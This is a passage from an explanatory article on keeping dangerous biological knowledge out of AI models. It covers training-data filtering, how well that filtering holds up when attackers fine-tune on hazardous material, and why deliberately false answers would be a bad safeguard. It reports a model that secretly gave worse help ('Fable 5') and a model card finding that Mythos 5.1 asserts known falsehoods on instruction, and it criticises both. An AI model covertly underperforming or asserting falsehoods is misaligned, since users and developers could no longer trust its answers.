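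The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, with no observed loss of general ability. Earlier protections had failed within a few hundred steps of further training on dangerous material, but the filtered models held out for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (fragments of words). O'Brien and colleagues note that this is not a very large amount of training in absolute terms. They think an attacker would find it harder to collect good training material than to do the training itself.

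The filtered models could still use relevant text when it was supplied with a question, as it would be if they could search the web. Filtering also suits facts better than attitudes, since earlier attempts to make models safer by removing toxic writing had mixed results.

A broad filter such as the simple blocklist also leaves a model ignorant of much harmless biology, so its ignorance does not reveal which topics the developers considered dangerous. A very precise filter would leave a small gap in an otherwise well-informed model, and anyone who found it would learn what the developers considered dangerous. The list of removed documents would show this far more directly. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code but, as a precaution, did not release the removed text.

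Filtering training data has not replaced refusals in the strongest models. The September 2026 card lists classification among Anthropic's methods for filtering that data but does not say what the company removed. The resulting model could still meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, so the company relies on filters when people use it. Removing material from the training data also cannot help with discoveries the model makes by itself, such as the cryptographic weaknesses.

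### False answers

A system could also deliberately give false answers to hazardous questions. If these looked like true answers, users could not identify sensitive subjects from refusals. However, false answers would fool students more reliably than weapons laboratories. Like the wartime censors' decoy elements, they would probably fail against specialists, who can check them against a textbook or an experiment.

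False answers would also do direct harm. A toxicologist who asks about a dangerous dose and gets a wrong figure may act on it, while one who gets a refusal will look elsewhere. And since filters make mistakes, some false answers would go to people who asked harmless questions. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a system that handled a million harmless questions would answer 10,000 of them falsely.

A wider problem with lying is that users could no longer take any answer at face value. The hidden limit in Fable 5 was milder, since the model gave worse help and not deliberately false statements, yet it caused enough anger that the company dropped the secrecy within about a day. The limit affected only about three requests in ten thousand, but researchers who build AI systems could not know whether a poor answer was the best the model could do. Developers generally treat a willingness to assert falsehoods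 as a defect. Anthropic's September card, for example, lists as a fault that Mythos 5.1 more often follows instructions to assert claims it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low.
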